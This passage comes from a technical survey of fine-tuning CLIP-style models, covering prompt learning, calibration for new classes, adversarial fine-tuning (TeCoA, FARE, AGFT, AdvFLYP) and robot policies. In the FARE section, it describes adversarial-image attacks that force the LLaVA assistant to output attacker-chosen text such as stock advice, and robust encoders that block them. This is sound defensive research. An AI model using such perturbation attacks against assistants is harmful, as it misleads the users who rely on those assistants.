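where $e_c$ stands for the name of class c, and $h(t_c)$ serves as the class embedding. Training minimises the classification loss on a few labelled images per class, and the gradients pass through the frozen text encoder to the vectors. With 16 images per class and a ResNet-50 CLIP, CoOp beat hand-written prompts by about 15 points on average over eleven datasets. These include ImageNet and collections of cars, flowers, textures, satellite images and human actions.

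All classes normally share the same learned vectors, so a user can put any new class name after them. To test how well this works, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, split each dataset's classes in half. They trained on one half and tested each half separately, so the model could assign only new class names to images of new classes.

CoOp did badly on the new classes, and they proposed CoCoOp (Conditional Context Optimization) as a remedy. A small network reads the image's embedding and produces a vector π(x), which CoCoOp adds to every prompt vector:

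$$v_m(x)=v_m+\pi(x)$$

They reasoned that a prompt that adapts to each image would depend less on the particular classes in the training data. Adapting the prompt makes classification slower, because the class embeddings now differ from image to image. A classifier with 1,000 classes has to run 1,000 prompts through the text encoder for every image.

The table gives results for a CLIP ViT-B/16. The first two columns are averages over the eleven datasets. The last two use prompts trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and cover the usual five shifts except ObjectNet.

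| Method | Trained classes | New classes | ImageNet | Mean of four shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.3% | 74.2% | 66.7% | 57.2% |
| CoOp | 82.7% | 63.2% | 71.5% | 59.3% |
| CoCoOp | 80.5% | 71.7% | 71.0% | 59.9% |

Compared with zero-shot CLIP, CoOp gained 13 points on average on the trained classes but lost 11 on the new ones. It did worse on the new classes of all eleven datasets, by 0.3 points on ImageNet and up to 21 on the human-action dataset. CoCoOp recovered most of this loss but still trailed zero-shot CLIP on seven datasets.

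Having 17 times as many trainable parameters (34,816 against 2,048) doesn't explain CoCoOp's advantage over CoOp. When Zhou and colleagues gave CoOp 60 vectors instead of 4, which made it almost as large as CoCoOp, its accuracy on ImageNet's new classes fell from 67.9% to 65.3%.

### Keeping one kind of accuracy and losing the other

CoOp's relative robustness on the ImageNet shifts is about +2 points, partly because the zero-shot classifier in the table uses a single template. With the 80 averaged templates, zero-shot CLIP scores 59.5% on the same four shifts, so CoOp is better described as keeping CLIP's accuracy under shift than as improving it.

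The losses on new classes come from other training runs, so the table alone doesn't prove that one prompt can both gain on shifted images and lose on new classes. Zhou and colleagues came closer to showing this when they used the prompts trained on ImageNet, unchanged, on the other ten datasets. CoOp averaged 63.9% and CoCoOp 65.7%, while zero-shot CLIP's average works out at about 65.1%. The CoOp prompt that had gained two points on shifted images of its trained classes therefore lost about one point on datasets with mostly different classes. Part of this small loss may come from zero-shot CLIP's hand-written prompts, which contain useful hints such as "a type of pet".

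The two kinds of accuracy can diverge because they depend on different class embeddings. The classifier compares both a sketch and a photograph of a dog with the embedding for "dog", which training has adjusted to distinguish dogs from the other trained classes. Training also changes the embedding for a new class, but the training data contains no images of that class to test whether the change is an improvement.

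### How a prompt moves every class

Freezing the text encoder fixes how it turns text into embeddings, but the embeddings still change when the text does. *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization* (2023) describes CoOp in these terms: every class embedding comes from passing the learned prompt through the encoder. If training changes the prompt vectors by a small amount Δv, the gap between the scores of classes a and b changes by about

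$$\kappa\,g(x)^{\top}(J_a-J_b)\,\Delta v$$

Here κ is the scale, g(x) is the image's embedding, and $J_c$ is the matrix of derivatives of class c's embedding with respect to the prompt.

Prompt learning can only work because the prompt and the class name interact inside the encoder. If the encoder just added a contribution from each, then, ignoring the rescaling to length 1, $J_a$ and $J_b$ would be equal, so every score would move by the same amount and no prediction would change. The same interaction moves the embeddings of new classes in ways that the training loss never measures.

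One remedy is to penalise the distance between the class embeddings produced by learned prompts and those produced by hand-written prompts. KgCoOp (2023) does this and averages 80.7% accuracy on trained classes and 73.6% on new ones, nearly the zero-shot level. MERGETUNE, applied to an already trained CoOp prompt, reaches 80.8% and 74.0%.

Marouf, Oublal and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, argue that a single prompt can't serve both aims well. In all eight cases they measured, the gradients of the classification loss and the penalty pointed in opposing directions at the end of training. This is weak evidence, because the two gradients have to cancel wherever the sum of the loss and the penalty is at a minimum. Stronger evidence is that none of seven other single-prompt designs clearly beat retuning the strength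 of the penalty.

Their own method trains one prompt for each aim and mixes the resulting class embeddings. Its harmonic mean of the two accuracies was only 0.8 points higher than MERGETUNE's when it started from CoOp, and 0.3 points higher when it started from KgCoOp.

### Scores that are too low

Another problem arises when the model must choose among new and trained classes together. Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, fully fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/32 on half the classes of each of eight datasets, then tested it with all classes as possible answers. Accuracy rose from 59.3% to 86.4% on the trained classes and fell from 57.4% to 39.1% on the new ones.

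The model could still tell the new classes apart, but it had become worse at deciding whether an image belonged to a new class or to one in the training data. Across Mai and colleagues' experiments, which also covered ResNets trained on ImageNet and on office objects, accuracy on new classes did not fall when only new classes were possible answers. The features had even improved, which they checked without the classification head by assigning each image to the class with the nearest average feature vector.

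The training loss explains why. For a class c that is not the correct answer for image x, one step of gradient descent changes its class vector by

$$w_c\leftarrow w_c-\eta\,p_c(x)\,g(x)$$

where η is the learning rate and $p_c(x)$ is the probability the model gives to class c. A new class is never the correct answer, so every step pushes its vector away from a training image. The vectors of the new classes all move in much the same direction, which lowers their scores but largely preserves their order.

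The correction is to add a constant γ to the score of every new class:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_c\big[f_c(x)+\gamma\,\mathbb 1(c\text{ is new})\big]$$

In this invented example, the model was fine-tuned on cats and dogs, while horses and cows are new.

| Photograph | Cat | Dog | Horse | Cow | Prediction | Prediction with γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 12 | 14 | 11 | 8 | Dog | Horse |
| Dog, clear | 13 | 19 | 10 | 9 | Dog | Dog |
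| Dog, blurred | 11 | 15 | 12 | 9 | Dog | Horse |
| Cow | 10 | 13 | 12 | 11 | Dog | Horse |

In the first row, a γ of 4 raises the horse image's "horse" score from 11 to 15, just above its "dog" score of 14. The clear dog is still classified correctly, but the blurred dog is now classified as a horse, because its "horse" score rises from 12 to 16, above its "dog" score of 15. Any γ above 3 corrects the horse but misclassifies the blurred dog. No γ can correct the cow, because "horse" gets the same bonus and stays ahead.

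Choosing γ is the hard part because the user has no images of the new classes. The table gives CLIP's results for different choices of γ.

| | Trained classes | New classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 59.3% | 57.4% | 58.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.4% | 39.1% | 62.8% |
| γ from the average score gap on training images | 85.3% | 48.2% | 66.8% |
| γ from treating some trained classes as new | 47.1% | 67.8% | 57.4% |
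| γ chosen on the test images | 75.6% | 62.8% | 69.3% |

The first estimate recovered half of the loss on new classes and lowered accuracy on the trained ones by only about one point. The second overshot badly here, but it raised accuracy on new classes from 3.5% to 54.0% for a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The last row uses the test labels, so it is an upper limit on what a constant can do, and a user could not expect to reach it.

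The results also depend on how the model was trained. They held up well with SGD, but optimisers such as Adam caused real damage unless the learning rate was low. Freezing the head made the features worse, probably because training could then lower the missing classes' scores only by changing the features. This may have contributed to the large loss on missing bird species that Nam and colleagues found after fine-tuning with a frozen zero-shot head.

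Calibration can't improve CoOp's 63.2% accuracy on new classes. In that test, the model chooses only among new classes, so adding γ to all their scores doesn't change which class scores highest. CoOp's errors there are confusions between new classes, like the cow in the example.

Zhou and colleagues also tested both halves of the classes in one list, where CoOp scored 65.6% and zero-shot CLIP 65.2%. In the two separate tests, CoOp had averaged 73.0% and CLIP 71.8%, so merging the lists lowered CoOp's score by 7.4 points and CLIP's by 6.6. The comparison is rough because the halves may differ in size, but it suggests that a bias towards trained classes is only a small part of CoOp's problem.

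### R-Adapter

Small modules inside the encoders can change more than a prompt can. *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024; not the StarFT group) presents R-Adapter, which adds a trainable matrix A after the attention and feed-forward blocks of every layer in both encoders. The module turns a block's output X into X + XA.

Because the module is linear, it can be folded into the frozen weight matrix $W_0$ before it, and the finished model runs as fast as the original. The folding also allows a form of WiSE-FT:

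$$W=W_0(I+\alpha A)$$

This is exactly the weighted average of the original and adapted layers, and Kim and colleagues use α = 0.5. During training they also switch modules off at random and keep a running average of the module weights. Their contrastive loss counts every caption of the right class as a match, whereas FLYP treats the caption of one husky image as a mismatch for another husky image in the same batch.

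R-Adapter trains 20.5 million parameters for a ViT-B/16, about 13% of those in the two encoders. After training on all of ImageNet, it scored 82.0% on ImageNet and averaged 64.8% on the five shifts, while WiSE-FT scored 81.7% and 63.0%. With 16 images per class, a version that trains about 60,000 parameters scored 71.7% on ImageNet and 61.6% on the four shifts in the CoOp table, about two points higher on the shifts than CoOp or CoCoOp.

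The method's robustness comes mostly from scaling its modules down with α, not from their small size. In tests on a ViT-B/32, the plain modules averaged 47.7% on the shifts, below zero-shot CLIP's 48.7%. Scaling them down added 5.8 points, and the complete method reached 54.3%. Training few parameters doesn't protect accuracy on new classes either. *MMLoP* (2026) reports that a LoRA version of CLIP scores 85.3% on trained classes but 70.6% on new ones, which is also below zero-shot CLIP's 74.2%.

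### The trade-off in 2026

*Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores on the eleven-dataset test. Its method, TASP, trains a linear classifier on frozen image features. It treats each class name as an extra training image and penalises the classifier's distance from the zero-shot head. On new classes it uses the zero-shot head, so it can't lose accuracy there.

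The table shows their figures, with 16 training images per class. PE-Core B and L are Meta's Perception Encoder models.

| Base model | Method | Trained classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Zero-shot | 69.3% | 74.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DeAR, the best without extra data | 85.9% | 79.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | PromptKD with ATPrompt, the best with extra data | 87.1% | 81.8% |
| PE-Core B | CoOp | 89.2% | 81.3% |
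| PE-Core B | KgCoOp | 88.6% | 86.8% |
| PE-Core B | PromptSRC | 90.2% | 86.3% |
| PE-Core B | TASP, zero-shot on new classes | 89.8% | 85.8% |
| PE-Core L | TASP, zero-shot on new classes | 92.7% | 88.9% |

Most of the progress on new classes comes from better base models. PE-Core L reaches 88.9% without any adaptation, seven points above the best adapted CLIP. However, a better base model doesn't stop CoOp from reducing accuracy on new classes, which still falls by 4.5 points on PE-Core B.

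The loss of accuracy on new classes is avoidable. KgCoOp and PromptSRC, which both keep the learned prompt close to the hand-written one, slightly exceed PE-Core B's zero-shot accuracy on these classes, by at most one point, though PromptSRC's figure excludes training runs that collapsed. On the older CLIP, DeAR gained 5.5 points on classes it had no training images for, so training on some classes can help with others.

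TASP has the opposite weakness to CoOp. With PE-Core L and 16 images per ImageNet class, it scores 84.7% on ImageNet, compared with 83.5% in Meta's zero-shot results for the same model, but 82.8% on the four shifts, compared with 83.9%. Different prompts may account for some of the one-point loss on the shifts, but Radford and colleagues also found in 2021 that training a linear classifier on CLIP's features raised accuracy on ImageNet and lowered it under distribution shift.

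TASP's results also depend on testing trained and new classes separately, because this determines which head to use. A user with both kinds of class in one list would have to make the scores of two differently trained heads comparable, a problem Mai and colleagues could only partly solve. Bensaid and colleagues tried training a single classifier with only names for the new classes, but on validation data the plain zero-shot head did better on those classes.

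## Fine-tuning CLIP to resist adversarial images

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered very slightly to make a classifier fail. CLIP has almost no resistance to such images. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) lowered the average accuracy of a CLIP ViT-L/14 on 13 datasets from 73.1% to 0.0% by changing each colour value by at most 2 steps out of 255.

Adversarial fine-tuning is meant to make a model more robust, whereas ordinary fine-tuning is meant to improve accuracy on a task and may reduce robustness as a side effect. The side effect of adversarial fine-tuning is lower clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered images.

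### Small changes chosen to cause errors

Let x be an image of class y, and let $f_k$ be the model's score for class k. An image z is adversarial if

$$\arg\max_k f_k(z)\neq y\qquad\text{and}\qquad \|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

The norm $\|z-x\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single colour value, and ε is the limit on that change. Colour values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so an ε of 1/255 allows a change of one step.

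Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose the gap between two classes' scores is a weighted sum of these values, with every weight either 0.001 or −0.001. Changing each value by 2/255 in the most harmful direction moves the gap by

$$150{,}528\times0.001\times\tfrac{2}{255}\approx1.18$$

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by only about 0.003.

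Tests of robustness to natural shifts use the same images for every model, such as the paintings in ImageNet-R, but an attacker computes adversarial images for a particular model, usually with full access to its weights. Measured adversarial accuracy therefore depends on the attack as well as the model. It is an upper limit on accuracy against the strongest possible attack, because a better attack may find errors that a weaker one missed.

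Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack. It repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the classification loss:

$$x_{s+1}=\Pi\big[x_s+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x_s,y)\big]$$

Here α is the step size, and Π clips each value to within ε of the original. AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, is usually stronger than this attack.

Adversarial training uses such attacks to produce its training images:

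$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(z),y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximization seeks the most harmful permitted change to each image, which training approximates with a few PGD steps. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the altered images. The two have to alternate because changing the weights θ also changes which altered images the model misclassifies.

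### TeCoA and FARE

Mao, Geng and colleagues, in *Understanding Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, first released in 2022, looked for a way to make CLIP robust on tasks it had not been fine-tuned for. Their method, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), fine-tunes the image encoder on ImageNet and keeps the text encoder frozen. Write φ(z) for the encoder's output before CLIP rescales it to length 1, $w_k$ for the embedding of class name k, and κ for the usual scale. The loss on an altered image z is

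$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(z,y)=-\log\frac{e^{\kappa\cos(\phi(z),\,w_y)}}{\sum_k e^{\kappa\cos(\phi(z),\,w_k)}}$$

Schlarmann and colleagues object that the only text in this loss is the names of ImageNet's classes, so training can damage the match between images and all other text. The loss also doesn't depend on the length of φ(z), because a cosine depends only on direction. Length doesn't matter for zero-shot classification, but it does for some larger systems that use the encoder's output without rescaling it.

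Their own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), uses neither labels nor text. It keeps the output for every altered image close to the original encoder's output, $\phi_0(x)$, for the unaltered one:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\|^2$$

Because z can be the unaltered image, a low loss also keeps the clean output near its original value. FARE's loss resembles the penalty on representation changes used in ordinary fine-tuning, except that FARE applies the penalty to the worst nearby image and has no task loss.

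Schlarmann and colleagues prove that keeping the output close also preserves the scores for any text t with embedding h(t):

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),h(t))-\cos(\phi_0(x),h(t))\big|\le\frac{2\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|}{\max(\|\phi(x)\|,\|\phi_0(x)\|)}$$

If the output moves by 1% of its length, no cosine can change by more than 0.02. That could still reverse a decision between the labels "wolf" and "husky" if their cosines differ by 0.03, because one could rise while the other falls. The theorem explains why FARE should preserve zero-shot accuracy, but experiments are needed to measure how much it preserves.

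The table gives results for a ViT-L/14 after two epochs on ImageNet. The last three columns are averages over 13 datasets that the researchers did not use for fine-tuning. They measured adversarial accuracy with two attacks from AutoAttack, each with 100 steps.

| Model | ε in training | ImageNet, clean | Other datasets, clean | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | – | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
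| TeCoA | 2/255 | 80.2% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 74.2% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 75.2% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 70.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

TeCoA shows the same trade-off as ordinary fine-tuning. With training at 2/255, clean accuracy rose by 5 points on ImageNet, whose labels the model had seen, but fell by 13 points on the other datasets. FARE lost only 6 points on those datasets, but its robust accuracy at the larger attack size was 6.5 points lower than TeCoA's.

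FARE's advantage over TeCoA is clearest when the two have similar clean accuracy. On the other datasets, FARE trained at 4/255 has a clean accuracy of 61.1%, and TeCoA trained at 2/255 has 60.0%. At an attack size of 4/255, FARE leads by 5.4 points.

FARE's half-point lead over TeCoA when both are trained at 4/255 means little, because it comes mostly from one of the 13 datasets, PCAM. The task in PCAM is to tell whether a tissue image contains a tumour. A model that always gives the same answer scores about 50% on it, and no attack can lower that score. Under attack, FARE scores 50.2% on PCAM and TeCoA 44.0%. Without PCAM, both average about 31%.

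The loss of clean accuracy also varies widely between datasets. After training at 4/255, accuracy at classifying types of cars fell from 77.9% to 63.8% with FARE and 37.9% with TeCoA. On EuroSAT's satellite images, it fell from 62.6% to 18.3% with FARE and 22.5% with TeCoA, so FARE's training objective does not protect clean accuracy there.

FARE did better than TeCoA inside LLaVA, an assistant that passes CLIP's unrescaled image features to a language model. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced LLaVA's CLIP encoder with each model, without retraining the rest. LLaVA's average score on two captioning and two question-answering datasets fell from 76.2 to 65.0 with FARE and to 55.2 with TeCoA, both trained at 4/255. They also tried to make LLaVA output one of six chosen texts, such as advice to sell stocks, using 10,000 attack steps at 4/255. The attack succeeded in all 150 trials with the original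 encoder and in none with either replacement.

### Guidance from the original model

Later methods try to recover the clean accuracy that TeCoA loses. PMG-AFT, from *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024), keeps TeCoA's classification loss and adds guidance from the original model. The 2026 paper *Finetune Like You Pretrain* writes this guidance as

$$R=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(z)\,\|\,p_0(z)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(z)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big)$$

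where $p_\theta$ and $p_0$ are the class probabilities of the fine-tuned and original models, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The first term pulls the two models' predictions together on the altered image z. The second pulls the fine-tuned model's predictions on z towards its own predictions on the clean image x. The first term has an obvious weakness, since the original model is easily fooled and may itself be wrong about z.

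Cui, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *AGFT*, avoid this by taking the original model's predictions on the clean image. Their method, alignment-guided fine-tuning, uses these probabilities in place of the label. TeCoA's target for a photograph of a wolf is 100% "wolf", but the original CLIP might give "husky" 5%, and AGFT keeps that information about which classes are similar. The target for class k is

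$$q_k=\frac{e^{\gamma\kappa\cos(\phi_0(x),\,w_k)}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma\kappa\cos(\phi_0(x),\,w_j)}}$$

and the loss on the altered image z is

$$L_{\text{AGFT}}=-\sum_k q_k\log\frac{e^{\kappa\cos(\phi(z),\,w_k)}}{\sum_j e^{\kappa\cos(\phi(z),\,w_j)}}$$

Cui and colleagues set κ to 180 and γ to 0.4, so the target uses a scale of 72. If the original cosines for wolf, husky and fox are 0.28, 0.25 and 0.20, the targets are about 89%, 10% and 0.3%.

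The fine-tuned model's scale is still 180, so it can match these targets with differences between cosines only 40% as large as before. In the original CLIP, the highest cosine for a clean image exceeded the average over all classes by 0.075. This gap fell to 0.029 after AGFT, 39% of its original size, but hardly changed after TeCoA.

The table shows their results for a ViT-B/32, with perturbations limited to 1/255 in both training and testing. The averages cover 15 datasets, including ImageNet, which they used for fine-tuning. Leaving ImageNet out changes the clean and PGD averages by at most half a point.

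| Method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 66.2% | 6.2% | – |
| TeCoA | 56.9% | 38.5% | 37.0% |
| PMG-AFT | 59.2% | 41.7% | 40.1% |
| AGFT | 61.4% | 46.6% | 42.8% |

AGFT recovers about half of the clean accuracy that TeCoA loses. Its lead over PMG-AFT is 4.9 points under PGD but only 2.7 under AutoAttack, so the PGD scores overstate the improvement. Protecting against larger image changes still reduces clean accuracy more. When Cui and colleagues trained and tested AGFT with changes of up to 4/255, it scored 49.5% on clean images and 21.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 38.2% and 13.2% for TeCoA.

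### Returning to the contrastive loss

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* questions the use of ImageNet as well as the classification loss. Its method, AdvFLYP, builds on FLYP, which keeps CLIP's contrastive loss during ordinary fine-tuning. AdvFLYP trains on a million image-text pairs from LAION-400M. PGD alters all the images in a batch together to make them harder to match with their captions, and the image encoder learns to match them anyway.

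The full version adds two penalties. One is PMG-AFT's penalty on changes in predictions. The other applies when the fine-tuned encoder's embedding of an altered image differs from the original encoder's embedding of the same altered image or from the fine-tuned encoder's embedding of the clean image.

The researchers also retrained the earlier methods on ImageNet. All models in the table are ViT-B/32s, trained and attacked at 1/255. The averages cover 14 datasets other than ImageNet.

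| Method | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.0% | 3.1% | 0.05% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.9% | 21.0% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 33.8% | 32.2% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 35.9% | 33.9% |
| AdvFLYP, contrastive loss only | 54.3% | 36.0% | 34.9% |
| AdvFLYP, penalty on predictions | 53.9% | – | 37.4% |
| AdvFLYP, penalty on embeddings | 57.5% | – | 35.0% |
| AdvFLYP, both penalties | 55.8% | 39.2% | 37.7% |

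The penalty that keeps embeddings stable raises clean accuracy by 3.2 points and leaves adversarial accuracy unchanged, while the penalty that keeps predictions stable raises adversarial accuracy by 2.5 points and slightly lowers clean accuracy. The earlier methods fit this pattern. FARE constrains embeddings and keeps the most clean accuracy, while PMG-AFT constrains predictions. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead limits how far an image's representation may drift, and sets that limit by how the original text encoder responds near it.

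The web data seems to matter as much as the loss. Applying FLYP directly to ImageNet, with captions made from class names, did no better than the earlier methods. Detailed machine-written captions for ImageNet's images helped, but less than the web pairs did. AdvFLYP's robustness is limited to small changes to an image. Under AutoAttack, the full version's accuracy falls from 37.7% at 1/255 to 20.4% at 2/255 and 4.0% at 4/255.

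Rankings can change with the training recipe. In the AdvFLYP experiments, FARE is far less robust than TeCoA, but in Schlarmann and colleagues' experiments the two were nearly equal when trained and tested at an attack size of 2/255. The AdvFLYP experiments used a smaller encoder and trained with two PGD steps per image instead of ten. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that TeCoA was also originally trained with a two-step attack, using ten epochs of SGD, and that it improved with ten steps and two epochs of AdamW.

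Differences between evaluations can be much larger. TGA-ZSR, a method that keeps the model's attention on the regions matching the class name, scores 39.9% under AutoAttack in Cui and colleagues' results. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, it scores 0.07% under the same attack, despite reaching 37.9% under PGD. Different datasets can't explain this gap, so at least one result probably reflects a problem with the implementation or the attack.

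### Replacing one layer at a time

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, investigated which layers make an adversarially trained CLIP robust. They replaced the original model's parts with those of a FARE model, working from the input towards the output, and measured accuracy after each replacement.

On Caltech256, a set of images of everyday objects, replacing only the layer that turns image patches into vectors raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from 0% to 55.0%. Also replacing the first attention module raised it to 80.7%. Replacing the remaining layers added little.

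The new first layer responds less to fine detail and more to broad shapes, which should weaken pixel-level noise. The first attention module's output also now barely depends on its input. Nie and colleagues compared the module's output for a plain white image with its outputs for 500 other images. The average cosine similarity was 0.95 in the FARE model and 0.37 in the original.

On flowers, food and cars, however, which weren't used for fine-tuning, both clean and adversarial accuracy fell as Nie and colleagues replaced more of the deeper layers. They conclude that adversarial training makes these layers overfit ImageNet. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by fine-tuning on another dataset and checking whether accuracy then fell on different datasets.

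The adversarial scores should also be read with caution. In this study, FARE averaged 56.2% on clean images and 52.8% under an AutoAttack component at 4/255, a drop of only 3.4 points. In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, the corresponding model fell from 61.1% to 32.4%. TeCoA's accuracy under PGD was also nearly the same at 1/255 (48.7%) and 4/255 (48.4%), although the larger attack should reduce it much more.

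This may be because the altered images were made to fool the original CLIP and then reused on the other models. Schlarmann and colleagues found that images made to fool systems with the original encoder had little effect once a robust encoder replaced it. If the images were reused here, replacing the first layer might protect the model partly by making it different from the original CLIP. The finding about clean accuracy doesn't depend on the attack, so it is the stronger evidence that changing the deeper layers does harm.

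Nie and colleagues used their results to design R-Adapt, which leaves all of CLIP's weights frozen. It blurs the input slightly and mixes a fixed set of values into the first attention module's output. The version that learns these values from 2,000 altered images averaged 67.0% clean accuracy over 16 datasets, compared with 69.8% for the original model and 56.2% for FARE. Attacks aimed at R-Adapt itself are needed to confirm its reported adversarial accuracy of 57.2% at 4/255.

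### Accuracy on natural variations

Training CLIP to resist tiny pixel changes does not make it better at handling unusual photographs. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on classification, segmentation (outlining objects) and answering questions about images. Six were adversarially trained versions of CLIP, four using FARE and two using TeCoA, and in most cases they did worse than ordinary CLIP.

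The tests included ImageNet-A and RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading words attached. The adversarially trained models scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, below ordinary CLIP on both. SigLIP 2 was the most robust family overall.

A third test used generated pictures of animals in odd scenes, such as green dogs wearing clothes on a foggy day. Ordinary CLIP scored only 38.3% on these. Jia and colleagues call the pictures natural adversarial examples because nobody altered their pixels. But they searched for prompts whose pictures would fool a classifier, so the low score is poor evidence of how often CLIP fails on ordinary photographs.

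The audit compares families of models, so differences in size and architecture may affect its results. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* makes a more controlled comparison of the same ViT-B/32 before and after adversarial training at 1/255. All the images in this table are clean.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59.8% | 65.1% | 39.5% | 33.3% | 29.7% |
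| PMG-AFT | 61.7% | 59.9% | 36.9% | 21.5% | 12.3% |
| AdvFLYP, both penalties | 52.4% | 60.4% | 37.1% | 22.4% | 13.3% |

Average accuracy on the four shifts fell by 9.2 points with PMG-AFT and 8.6 with AdvFLYP. But PMG-AFT gained two points on ImageNet, so an evaluation on ImageNet alone would not have shown the drop.

The losses are largest on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A and smallest on sketches. Nie and colleagues found that adversarially trained encoders suppress fine detail, which might explain this pattern. Losing detail may make a small object in a cluttered photograph unrecognisable, while a drawing can still be recognised from its outline. The three models' scores fit this explanation, but they don't separate the effect of lost detail from the effects of other changes that fine-tuning made.

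## Robot policies fine-tuned from vision-language models

A vision-language-action model controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction, such as "wipe the whiteboard". Developers start from a vision-language model, which writes answers to questions about images, and train it further on demonstrations recorded by people steering a robot. The resulting model is much larger than most CLIP models and outputs movements instead of class scores, so it is a good test of whether the findings from image classifiers hold more widely.

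The usual design has three parts. A vision encoder turns the camera images into vectors, a language model processes these together with the instruction, and an action module turns the result into movements. *MAPS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, among the typical vision encoders. Some models have no separate action module and output actions as tokens, as a language model outputs words.

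A model that chooses a robot's actions is called a policy. Training it on a set D of demonstrations minimises

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a,T)\in D}\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s,T)$$

where T is the instruction, s is what the robot observes, a is what the demonstrator did, and $\pi_\theta(a\mid s,T)$ is the probability the policy gives to that action. This is the usual classification loss with an action in place of the class label.

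Unlike a classifier's mistake, a robot's mistake changes what it sees next, often to something that no demonstration covered. If a policy had a 1% chance of making a mistake that ruins the task at each of 100 decisions, it would finish the task 37% of the time. At 2%, it would finish 13% of the time.

### RETAIN

*Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (Yadav, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether weight averaging helps when a general policy learns a new task from few demonstrations. Its method, RETAIN, averages the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned policies by the same rule as WiSE-FT, where α is again the share given to the fine-tuned weights.

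The real-robot experiments used a seven-joint robot arm and a policy called π0-FAST-DROID. Its training data included 76,000 demonstrations from DROID, a public dataset, and more from the company Physical Intelligence. The new tasks were wiping a whiteboard, with 50 demonstrations, and putting a plate in a dish rack, with 100. Each task's demonstrations came from a single setting, with small changes such as the eraser's position.

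They also used LIBERO, a simulator for robot arms. The base model there was a π0 policy trained on 117 simulated tasks, and each of the three new tasks had about 45 demonstrations.

Every policy was tested on the new task as demonstrated, on altered versions of it (for example, with other objects, backgrounds or camera angles), and on earlier tasks. The altered versions correspond to shifted images in tests of classifiers, while the earlier tasks are closer to classes missing from the fine-tuning data.

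Yadav and colleagues compared RETAIN with five other ways of training:

- full fine-tuning on the new demonstrations alone
- co-fine-tuning, which mixes in some of the pretraining data
- LoRA
- fine-tuning with the language model frozen
- training on the new task without any robot pretraining

RETAIN can start from either of the first two, and it usually did better with co-fine-tuning.

### Success on new and old tasks

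On the real robot, the baselines scored about 70% to 80% on the tasks as demonstrated but averaged only 30% to 50% on altered versions. RETAIN scored close to 80% on altered versions of the whiteboard task and over 60% on altered versions of the plate task. It was competitive with the baselines on the tasks as demonstrated and about as good as the pretrained policy on earlier tasks.

These scores come from only ten trials for each test of a new task and 44 trials, covering 17 instructions, for the test of earlier tasks. With ten trials and a true score of 50%, the standard error is about 16 points. RETAIN's lead on the whiteboard is probably too large to be due to chance, but its smaller lead on the plates would be weak evidence by itself.

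The real-robot scores also include partial credit. On the whiteboard task, a robot earned 0.2 for picking up the eraser, 0.8 for making the wiping motion and 1.0 only for erasing at least 90% of the text. A robot that made the wiping motion every time but never erased that much would score 80%.

This scoring probably favours RETAIN. Yadav and colleagues observed that fully fine-tuned policies tended either to finish the task or to fail completely, while merged policies usually completed at least part of it. RETAIN's lead in finished tasks may therefore be smaller than its lead in points.

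The simulator counts only finished tasks and allows more trials, 50 for each altered scene and 200 for the earlier tasks. RETAIN again did better on altered versions and kept its performance on earlier tasks, but its lead over co-fine-tuning was smaller than on the real robot.

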